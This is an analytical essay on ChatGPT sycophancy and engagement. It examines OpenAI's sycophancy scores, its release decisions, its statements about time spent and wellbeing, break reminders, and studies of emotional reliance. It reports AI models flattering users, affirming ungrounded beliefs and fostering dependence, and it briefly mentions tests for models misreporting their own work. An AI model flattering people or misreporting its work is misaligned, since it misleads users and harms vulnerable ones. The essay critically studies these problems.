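OpenAI has also published better ways of predicting how a model will behave in use. In its system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated before release how often each model would produce disallowed content on a sample resembling real traffic, with users' identities removed. These estimates are imperfect because traffic changes over time and tests can't fully recreate the settings in which people use the model. But in earlier research, OpenAI found that such estimates could predict whether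 a new model would produce disallowed content much more often. An equivalent estimate for sycophancy would have been useful in April 2025.

### GPT-5 and the claim of "more than two-thirds"

OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025, three months after promising to add the tests. It had also changed how it trained the model, using conversations representative of real use, scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. Just after the rollback, one expert had told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

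OpenAI then measured the result offline, on a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad reply, and online, on a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests. The card calls the fast model that succeeded GPT-4o "gpt-5-main" and the slower reasoning model "gpt-5-thinking".

| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Change in live traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
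| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | not reported |

An October 2026 Digital Trends article, based on a *Wall Street Journal* report, repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy "by more than two-thirds". In offline tests, the default model's score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, a drop of 64%, which is just short of two-thirds. OpenAI's launch announcement gives the same result as a fall from 14.5% of replies to less than 6% and describes it as a cut of "more than half". The claim most likely comes from the live figures in the system card, which show reductions of 69% and 75% and which OpenAI called preliminary.

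The 69% fall is relative, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If 4% of GPT-4o's ordinary replies were sycophantic, the fall would leave about 1.2%, but if 20% were, it would leave about 6%, and a heavy user would still be flattered many times a week. The claim also concerns a model that is no longer ChatGPT's default, which OpenAI has changed more than once since then.

OpenAI used sycophancy scores in both training and testing, which raises a further difficulty. It does not explain who or what assigned the scores, or whether the offline test used the same grader as the training. If the grader was the same, the scores may have improved partly because it missed some flattery. Testing on live traffic helps with part of this problem, since the model can't have learned those conversations in advance, but the same grader would still miss the same kinds of flattery. The drop is large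 enough that GPT-5 very probably did flatter people less than GPT-4o, though it is harder to say how much less.

OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, the conflict seen with HH. It reported that GPT-5 made other measurable gains at the same time, but did not report how much the change lowered satisfaction, if at all.

### Missing scores and outside tests

The 2026 system cards are much less informative about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for the then-default model, has no sycophancy score in its safety sections. The August card for GPT-5.6 has none there either, and its table of contents lists no sycophancy section. The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report tests of whether the model misreports its own work and whether it respects restrictions, but give no figure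 for flattery or undue agreement.

OpenAI may well still run its sycophancy tests. It has also published tests of related harms: an addendum to the GPT-5 system card introduced evaluations of emotional reliance and of conversations with people who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. A model can do well on those and still praise a bad business plan. Without a current published sycophancy score, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the improvement of August 2025 has lasted.

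Sycophancy could rise gradually across updates, because OpenAI usually compares a model with the one just before it, as it did in its assurance about the warmer GPT-5. Suppose OpenAI accepts any update whose sycophancy score is no more than 5% worse than its predecessor's, because the difference might be noise. Ten updates that were each 5% worse would all pass, and together they would make the score 63% worse. A fixed limit prevents this. OpenAI seems to have had one in August 2025, when it announced that all four optional personalities met or exceeded its "bar" on internal sycophancy tests, but it did not publish that bar.

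Outside researchers have tested the newer models mostly on dangerous conversations. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes two such studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Earlier, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, director of the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

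This evidence is consistent with OpenAI's own figures, and it covers the cases where agreeing with users does the most harm. Everyday flattery has received less attention. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter and agree with him, and was less alarmed by the results than the users who say it is as bad as ever. Five informal attempts can't show how often ChatGPT flatters people, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its live measurement because that requires access to users' conversations.

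### Whether a behaviour problem has stopped a release

There is no documented case since May 2025 of OpenAI delaying, changing or cancelling a release of ChatGPT's default model because of sycophancy. This is only limited evidence that it never happened, because if a model fails an internal test and engineers retrain it before launch, the public sees only the launch.

The clearest public evidence of how OpenAI handles a bad offline result is its August 2026 update, which it released despite a worse result on self-harm. Before the release, OpenAI tested the new models in long conversations with realistic but adversarial simulated users and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its safety policies. On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline that tripled the share of messages breaking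 the policy. OpenAI released the model the same day it published the result. It said that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

As in April 2025, one check had pointed to a problem, and OpenAI went ahead after a test on real users came out well. But the August user test was better, because OpenAI was looking for harmful replies rather than signs that people liked the model. The offline conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the 9.9% failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol still did better than the default model OpenAI had launched in May, which scored 0.839. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of test.

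Online experiments are a weak check on rare events unless they are large. Suppose a dangerous reply occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and a new model doubles the rate. With 100,000 conversations for each model, OpenAI would expect about 10 such replies from the old model and 20 from the new one, too small a gap to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. With a million conversations each, the expected counts are 100 and 200, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI did not publish the size of its experiment. In May, it had also cited online experiments after a dip in its offline score for emotional reliance that was not statistically significant. It promised then, as it did this time, to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

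OpenAI now requires new models based on GPT-6 Astra to go through a blocking alignment evaluation before its employees can use them widely as coding agents. It adopted this rule because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act on its own. But OpenAI has not published a score for sycophancy in ChatGPT that would stop a release.

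## What OpenAI says ChatGPT is optimized for

Besides running release checks, OpenAI has often said publicly what it wants ChatGPT to do for people. In these statements, what OpenAI says it does with a quantity matters as much as which quantity it names. A company can record a quantity, pay attention to it, measure success by it or optimize for it, but only the last two mean that the quantity guides its decisions. For example, OpenAI could log how long everyone spends in ChatGPT and never use the figure to choose between two models. It could also choose models by how often people come back, ignore time spent, and still find that people were spending more time in the product.

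### April 2025: "long-term user satisfaction"

On 29 April 2025, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it uses feedback. None of its later statements comes as close to describing the training process, since engineers set how much weight each kind of feedback gets. OpenAI would break this promise if it gave instant clicks more weight than everything users think later, but it could still use clicks. It didn't specify how much weight long-term satisfaction would get or what counts as "long-term". A survey after a week and a survey after a year would both qualify, and they might favour different models.

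The same post promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities and a way to influence a conversation with real-time feedback. This is in slight tension with the lesson OpenAI drew, because people who enjoy flattery can use such controls to get more of it and may report being satisfied for a long time. OpenAI did say it would allow adjustments only where they were safe and feasible.

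On 4 August, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback, without describing the change, and that it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term". It had also replaced satisfaction with usefulness, which is closer to what people need from a product but harder to measure by asking them.

### August 2025: time, clicks and return visits

The August statement is OpenAI's fullest account of what ChatGPT is for. Turley told Heath in a Verge podcast interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, that he had spent quite a bit of time setting out the company's philosophy in the statement.

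OpenAI's central sentence is ambiguous about whether time spent and clicks still count as measures of success. "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks," OpenAI wrote, "we care more about" whether people leave having done what they came for. The first half says that OpenAI no longer uses these measures, while "care more about" leaves open that they might still count for something. A product team that treated time spent as its third most important measure would be consistent with the second half but not the first. OpenAI probably meant that it had dropped these measures, but the wording allows either reading.

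OpenAI's standard of "having done what you came for" suits most of the examples it chose, such as preparing for a tough conversation with a boss or understanding lab results, but it is harder to apply to someone who came for company or to hear that they were right. The student who talked over his quarrel every night got what he came for each time. OpenAI also says that it wants to help people "thrive in all the ways you want", which also lets users decide what thriving means. That answers the worry about paternalism, but it gives OpenAI nothing to measure when someone wants something that is bad for them. OpenAI did not explain how it finds out whether people did what they came for.

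OpenAI still tracks one form of engagement, which is whether people return within a day, a week or a month. It treats this as evidence that the product is useful, though people also return out of habit or loneliness. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits rather than session duration. That goes further than OpenAI did, but the misreading is easy to understand. Return visits are the only good sign OpenAI mentions that has a ready-made unit and a time span, so they are the first number a team would have for its dashboard.

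Tracking return visits instead of time spent also does little to limit time spent. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT cuts the average visit from 10 minutes to 8 but raises the average number of visits from four a week to six. People would then spend 48 minutes a week in ChatGPT instead of 40, yet a team that chose this version for its return rate could truthfully say it had never tried to increase time spent.

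"Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," OpenAI continues. Its example is ChatGPT Agent, which can book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox while the user does something else. "Often" is fair, because some good uses of ChatGPT, such as learning statistics, take many hours. But OpenAI offers no way to tell whether people spent less time because they finished sooner or because they got annoyed and left. OpenAI is also describing time per task. It hopes that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it "to do more for you" and will subscribe long term, so their total time could rise even if each task takes less.

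OpenAI presents subscriptions as proof that its goals match its users', reasoning that people will pay for ChatGPT if it helps them. For the goals to match, though, people would have to pay only because it helped them. The week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, it promised to restore the old model for paying subscribers, and some of those protesting the change had described GPT-4o as their only friend. Turley told Heath that this didn't feel like the type of thing he had wanted to build and called it a side effect worth studying.

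The statement closes with a test that OpenAI says it holds itself to: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" OpenAI counts only an unequivocal yes as passing. But the test depends on how OpenAI's staff feel, so two honest employees could disagree about the answer. It also covers only conversations in which someone wants support.

In the slightly different version Turley gave Heath, the question is whether you would confidently and unequivocally recommend ChatGPT to a family member who was struggling. When Heath suggested that the product hadn't met that bar, Turley replied that he didn't know if he could say so confidently, though ChatGPT had definitely fallen short in some instances. He added that he wanted to feel comfortable telling people to use ChatGPT *more* when they are struggling. That could be right if ChatGPT turns out to be good for them,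 but if OpenAI decided that ChatGPT had passed the test, it would be recommending more use to the people whose reliance on ChatGPT it worries about most.

### September 2025: a measurable promise about Sora

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, with a far more precise promise than it had made about ChatGPT. In *Sora 2*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives are better than if they had not used the app. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue Sora. Altman presented this as optimizing for "long-term user satisfaction", which gave a definition to the phrase OpenAI had used in April. He also said that OpenAI had built in periodic checks on users' mood and wellbeing.

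The promise specifies a quantity, a threshold, a time span and a consequence, and it is based on how people judge their lives instead of the product. A survey designer would still find it imprecise. For instance, the result depends heavily on who counts as a user. Suppose 1,000 people start using Sora and 600 quit within six months. If 240 of the remaining 400 say their lives are better, Sora passes with 60%. If OpenAI also asks the 600 who quit and 150 say the same, the share falls to 39% and Sora fails. Sora could also pass if 51% of users were slightly better off and the rest were much worse off. A comparison group would help, because nobody can observe the life they would have had without the app.

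Altman also wrote that OpenAI would help people who truly just want to "doom scroll and be angry", although it wants people to use the Sora app only if they think their time is well spent. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* contrasted the promise with the app's design, which relied on heavy personalization, social sharing and short videos with quick feedback, much like platforms that critics call addictive.

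Sora seems to have lasted about six months. On 24 March 2026 the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted the promise, then almost exactly six months old, and wrote that the experiment was over. He blamed distraction and cost, but this was his own interpretation. If he is right about the timing, hardly any users had been on Sora for six months, so a bad result on the promised test can't be why it closed. An earlier survey or the mood checks might have contributed, but OpenAI isn't known to have published results from either.

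OpenAI could ask ChatGPT's users the same question, since the test isn't specific to video. ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

### October 2025: rules for replies and goals for the company

Much of what OpenAI has written about users' interests concerns individual replies. For example, the Model Spec has a rule against sycophancy, and in the August statement OpenAI says that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer.

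OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, announced further changes to the Model Spec, which OpenAI said made longstanding goals more explicit. Under these changes, models should support and respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The changes deal more openly with the user's state of mind and the other people in their life than the April rule, which covered how a model treats a user's opinions and work.

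OpenAI went further for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company's updated rules for under-18s forbid ChatGPT to speak romantically, foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the rules also forbid terms of endearment. Outsiders can test a rule like that fairly easily by opening a teen account and trying to get ChatGPT to break it, whereas whether a reply "supports" someone's relationships is more a matter of judgement.

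Good replies can make conversations longer. ChatGPT needs only one message to say whether a user should break up with their boyfriend, but several to help them think it through. In October 2025, OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT tells the user that they deserve connection with others too, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better. A counsellor might well ask the same question, but it also invites another message.

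OpenAI's own goals affect decisions that the Model Spec's rules for replies don't determine. For example, if two candidate models follow the Model Spec equally well but people return to the second more often, the choice of which to release depends on what the company wants. The same is true of decisions that involve no reply, such as what to charge or where to put an advertisement. A stricter Model Spec is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to talk to people, but weak evidence of how OpenAI judges its own success.

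In the October post, OpenAI also introduced the phrase "healthy engagement", which makes engagement sound acceptable. It contrasts this with concerning patterns of use, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI describes only the concerning patterns, so "healthy" covers everything else. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day but still sees friends and does their job would presumably count as healthy, perhaps rightly. OpenAI does not say how much time would itself be a concern.

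### 2026: advertising, teenagers and "time back"

OpenAI made its firmest statement about time spent in ChatGPT when it announced that it would test advertisements. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January under Fidji Simo's name, lists among its principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This removes the ambiguity of OpenAI's August 2025 statement. Because it describes what OpenAI currently does, internal documents could also show it to be false, whereas it is hard to imagine them disproving a goal of helping people thrive.

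The claim is narrow, however. It doesn't mention return visits, messages or the number of users, so OpenAI could optimize for any of them without breaking its word. It also leaves out clicks, which the August statement had included. (Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, although a click on an advertisement isn't the kind OpenAI had in mind in August.)

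OpenAI also says that it prioritizes "user trust and user experience over revenue". Few of these statements rank one aim above another as this one does, but the ranking leaves out wellbeing. Trust is a poor substitute because affirmation alone can raise it, as Cheng and colleagues found. Another principle is that OpenAI optimizes ChatGPT's answers for what is "most helpful to you" and doesn't let advertisements influence them. When the ad trial began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* described it as putting the January principles into practice.

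Five months before the January announcement, Turley told Heath that OpenAI had no particular incentive to increase the time people spent on ChatGPT, because the product was free, people who liked it subscribed, and there was "no other angle there". Advertising gave OpenAI another way to make money from the free tier and the cheapest paid tier. The January promise may still be sincere, but OpenAI can no longer support it by pointing to a business that depends only on subscriptions.

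OpenAI's strongest statement about which goals come first applies only to teenagers. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026), OpenAI commits to putting teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". It also says that ChatGPT should remain a tool for learning and creativity and not become a substitute for real-world relationships. OpenAI doesn't name the other goals or give an example of a case where safety overrode one.

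On 1 August 2026, Willison (2026) reposted a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, that people want AI "to give time back" or to enhance time together. Brockman was writing about work at OpenAI, where many employees connect their ChatGPT to Slack. Their colleagues dislike it when somebody's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the person asked. His remark fits the August 2025 statement well, but it describes what people want and doesn't commit OpenAI to measuring or delivering anything.

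OpenAI does not promise in any of these written statements that ChatGPT will leave its users better off. The closest it comes is stating a goal of helping people thrive, which is an aim rather than a commitment to a result. Altman did promise a result, but it was for Sora and concerned how its users felt about their own lives.

### Break reminders

The break reminder, which OpenAI introduced with the August 2025 statement, is the product change that most directly addresses time spent. During a long session, a pop-up headed "Just checking in" tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks if this is a good time for a break. 9to5Mac compared it to the prompts used by video streaming services and social networks.

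The pop-up in OpenAI's sample has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A user who wants to leave because the conversation was going nowhere has to press "This was helpful" or close the app without answering. If OpenAI ever counted presses of "This was helpful" as a sign that people had done what they came for, the total would be too high.

OpenAI did not say how long a "long" session is. Shibu (2025), in *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, reported that the company had not announced how often the reminders would appear. Turley called them "overuse notifications" for people using ChatGPT in an extreme way, which suggests that most users would never see one. OpenAI also said that it would keep adjusting the reminders so that they feel natural and helpful. Adjusting them to minimise complaints would probably make them rarer and easier to dismiss, while adjusting them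 to get people to stop would probably do the opposite.

In July 2026, OpenAI made break reminders more frequent for teenagers who use ChatGPT for extended periods, again without specifying a number of minutes. From August, ChatGPT also reminded teenagers during extended use that they were talking to an AI, Axios reported. Teenagers decide for themselves whether to act on a break reminder, but parents with linked accounts can also set quiet hours.

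On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared. OpenAI wanted to show that its measures were working.

The figure can't show that the reminder works without a comparison, because all conversations end eventually. If a teenager who has been chatting for a long time has a 12% chance of pausing or stopping in any given minute, about 47% of such conversations would pause or stop within five minutes even if the reminder had no effect. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random half of the teenagers due to see one. If 47% of those who saw it paused or stopped and only 30% of the others did, the reminder would account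 for 17 percentage points.

It would also help to know what counts as a break. This statistic may not distinguish a teenager who stops for dinner from one who comes back six minutes later. The reminders are meant to build balanced habits, so total time over the following day or week would be a better measure than the next five minutes.

OpenAI's other figures look reassuring but leave out a lot of variation. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day in ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours without a break. If 98 teenagers spent 11 minutes a day and two spent three hours, the average would still be just over 14 minutes. Two percent of a million teenage users is 20,000 people. Neither The Indian Express nor InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek news report, says whether the 2% refers to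 a day, a month or some other period.

InfoCom adds that more than 80% of the teenagers with these very long sessions had made at least one request related to learning. That figure would include a teenager who asked only one homework question in three hours.

Still, the report is a step forward. In August, OpenAI promised to measure and publish what it was learning about teenagers, and two months later it released figures on time spent and presented low use as good news. OpenAI can evidently measure how long people spend in ChatGPT and what they do after a reminder, but it doesn't appear to have published the same figures for adults, who have had the reminders since August 2025.

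### The statements compared

The table covers OpenAI's goals and product promises but not its rules for individual replies. "None known" means OpenAI is not known to have published a result.

| Statement | Quantity named | Threshold | Time span | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: feedback in training | Long-term user satisfaction | None; "heavily" weighted | "Long-term", undefined | None known |
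| August 2025: success | Whether people did what they came for | None | None | None known |
| August 2025: return visits | Whether people come back | None | Daily, weekly or monthly | User counts, but no return rate |
| August 2025: "less time" | Time in the product | None | None | Average for teenagers only, October 2026 |
| August 2025: loved-one test | Whether OpenAI would feel reassured | An unequivocal yes | None | None known |
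| September 2025: Altman on Sora | Share of users who feel their lives are better | A majority | Six months | None known; the app reportedly ended in March 2026 |
| October 2025: "healthy engagement" | Signs of exclusive attachment | None | None | Estimates of how many weekly users show heightened attachment |
| January 2026: advertising | Time spent (not optimized for); trust and experience (ranked above revenue) | None | None | None known |
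| July 2026: teen break reminders | Extended time in ChatGPT | Not published | None | Nearly half paused or stopped within five minutes; no comparison group reported |
| August 2026: Brockman's remark | Time given back | None | None | None known |

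## Whether more use leaves people better off

OpenAI treats repeat visits to ChatGPT as evidence that it is useful. This is a reasonable first guess, but people also return to things they later regret using.

### Impulse and considered judgement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) begin *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host wants the guest to be happy but has only the empty bowl to go by, so the host refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how an online platform that cares only about its users' welfare can make the same mistake, because it can see what people do but not how much they benefit from it.

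In the model, a user works through a stream of items such as posts or videos. (For ChatGPT, an item might be one message and its reply.) Considered judgement, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 2, looks ahead and represents what the person really wants. Impulse, or system 1, reacts only to the current item, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without stopping to decide. The model has four main quantities:

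- *v̄* is the value that considered judgement gets from an average item while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the user would get from spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the "span", is the chance after each item that considered judgement still wants another.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to impulse.

A visit then has two phases. At first the user gets something out of the items, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the user has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to impulse, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Those extra items bring no value and still cost *W* each. If *T* is the number of items in a visit and *S* is the net benefit, then on average

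$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expression for *S* comes out negative, considered judgement foresees a bad bargain and the user stays away, so both figures are zero.

The table works through some invented cases, all with *W* = 1.

| Version of the product | *v̄* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
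| Original | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Moreish | 3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 3 | 1/2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow to get to the point | 1.5 | 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Raising the span to two-thirds and raising moreishness to 0.5 each lengthen the visit from two items to three, but the first change raises the benefit from 4 to 6, while the second cuts it to 3. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell these changes apart. If it kept raising moreishness, visits would grow to six items, at which point the user would get no benefit, and any further increase would make the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises use always leaves the user with exactly zero benefit.

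Their more general result applies to any range of possible products. If the version people use most is worse for them than the best available one, it must either be more moreish (more likely to keep them going on impulse) or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. The second can happen even when people behave sensibly. For example, they will use a chatbot more if it spreads over four replies what it could have said in two.

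Use can also be a good guide to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, maximising use comes close to maximising benefit. Someone debugging a program with ChatGPT usually stops when the program runs, so that use is probably not very moreish. Use is probably more moreish for someone who can't sleep and is talking to a model that ends every reply with a question.

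The model also offers some support for OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. In it, people decide whether to open the platform by considered judgement alone, and they correctly foresee how much time they will waste on impulse, so those whom the product would harm don't visit. With the numbers from one of Kleinberg and colleagues' illustrations, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.7 lengthens the visit from 2 items to about 4.3 but reduces the share of people who visit at all from 100% to about 38%. A company that tracked both figures would notice that something was wrong.

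This reassurance depends on two assumptions that may not hold for ChatGPT. The first is that users never open the app on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out habit, which may play a major role in overuse. The second is that users can accurately judge how much they benefit, but a flattering chatbot can distort that judgement.

### A choice between two versions

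Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT, A and B, and can somehow ask every user later whether using it left them better off. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Time in ChatGPT per day | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Users who return within a week | 60% | 66% |
| Users who later say they are better off | 70% | 55% |

B scores higher than A on both time spent and return rate, so it would still come out ahead if OpenAI stopped counting time spent and kept the return rate. OpenAI could then release B without breaking its promise about time spent, although 150 fewer people in every thousand would say they were better off. That measure, in the last row, is the only one that favours A, and OpenAI can't get it from its logs.

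In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, B's higher return rate would be a reason to think B is better for people. The example therefore assumes that some of B's users return out of habit or misjudge what it does for them. It also assumes their later answers are the better guide, which won't always be true.

Version B is 6 points ahead on return rate, and version A is 15 points ahead on the survey. OpenAI would choose A if it were willing to give up more than 0.4 points of return rate for each extra point on the survey. If it gave the survey no weight, it would choose B, even if it hoped its users would be better off.

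HH may have been a real example of version B, since it reportedly brought people back more often before OpenAI withdrew it. But nobody knows what HH's entry in the last row of the table would have been.

### ChatGPT's traffic and its users' answers

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing in 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's part, which examined ordinary use. To avoid having people read private conversations, the team used a language model to run about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million of them. Each check answered a specific question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Five broad checks tested for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and self-esteem issues, and twenty narrower ones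 ran only if a related broad check had found such signs.

The team concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than text. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most signs did appear three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. The team then compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Power users showed every sign more often, and some signs more than twice as often.

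Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 power users, who spoke mostly English, and found that emotional use was very uneven even among them. The typical user showed most signs of emotional use in fewer than 1% of conversations or not at all. In the top tenth of users, these signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. A change that affected only this group would barely affect an average over all users.

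Among the more active power users, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer over the following weeks, but a minority showed them increasingly often. The researchers say they can't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in those people's lives caused the increase.

In mid-November 2024, the team also offered users a survey of 11 multiple-choice questions through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. The survey received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random group and 1,743 from power users. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. Power users were also slightly more likely to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality.

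The survey questions were mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. One was about whether using ChatGPT had changed how much they wanted to interact with others, but a single round of answers can't show how anyone's life was changing. People also chose whether to respond. The survey pop-up appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so some of the people the researchers most wanted to hear from may never have seen it.

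### The month-long trial

For the second study, an experiment, researchers recruited 2,539 adults in the United States, gave them special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They offered $100 to those who finished, but only 981 people did. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three types of conversation, making nine conditions of about 109 people each.

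The modes were text, a distant, professional "neutral" voice, and a livelier "engaging" voice. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory. Others got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. Everyone could also use ChatGPT beyond the daily task.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Scale | First measured |
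|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1–4 | At the start |
| Socialising with other people | LSNS-6 | 0–5 | At the start |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | 1–5 | After one week |
| Problematic use | PCUS | 1–5 | After one week |

The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so the results leave out any change during that week, when ChatGPT's voice was new to most participants.

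On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Because all of them used ChatGPT, it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Answering daily questions about their feelings might also have had some effect.

Random assignment helps with comparing the conditions, but the published findings on those comparisons changed. Phang and colleagues reported that, among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text was. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. In the revised version of the full trial report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported no significant effects of the assigned modes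 or conversation types. The later result should replace the earlier one, though people still cite the claims about voice.

The earlier analysis was weak in any case, because participants decided how long to use ChatGPT after the researchers had assigned their conditions. If the engaging voice kept lonely people talking and text did not, people who used voice for an hour a day would differ from those who used text for an hour a day. Comparing them loses much of the benefit of randomization.

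A result of "no significant effect" also doesn't rule out a small one. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. If loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points (my assumption, for illustration), that would be 0.13 points on the four-point scale. Adjusting for people's starting scores would let the researchers detect somewhat smaller differences. So the trial makes large effects of mode over four weeks unlikely, but it could easily have missed an effect too small to matter to most people yet important across hundreds of millions of users.

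### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The finding that remained after revision is that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time spent using ChatGPT. By the end of the study, the top tenth socialised significantly less and showed significantly more dependence and problematic use. The most common condition in that group was the engaging voice with no set topic.

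The researchers assigned people a mode and a type of conversation but not an amount of use, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation. It could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect. Suppose 100 participants are going through a bad patch and 100 are not, and that 40 of the first group and 10 of the second become heavy users. Suppose also that, however much they use ChatGPT, half of the people in a bad patch and a tenth of the others get lonelier during the month. Then 42% of heavy users get lonelier (21 of 50), compared with 26% of everyone else (39 of 150).

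Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes some of this problem, but it can't account for later events such as a break-up in the second week. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, reports that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment, and those who saw ChatGPT as a friend, were more likely to fare badly. These traits could easily affect both how much people use a chatbot and how they feel a month later.

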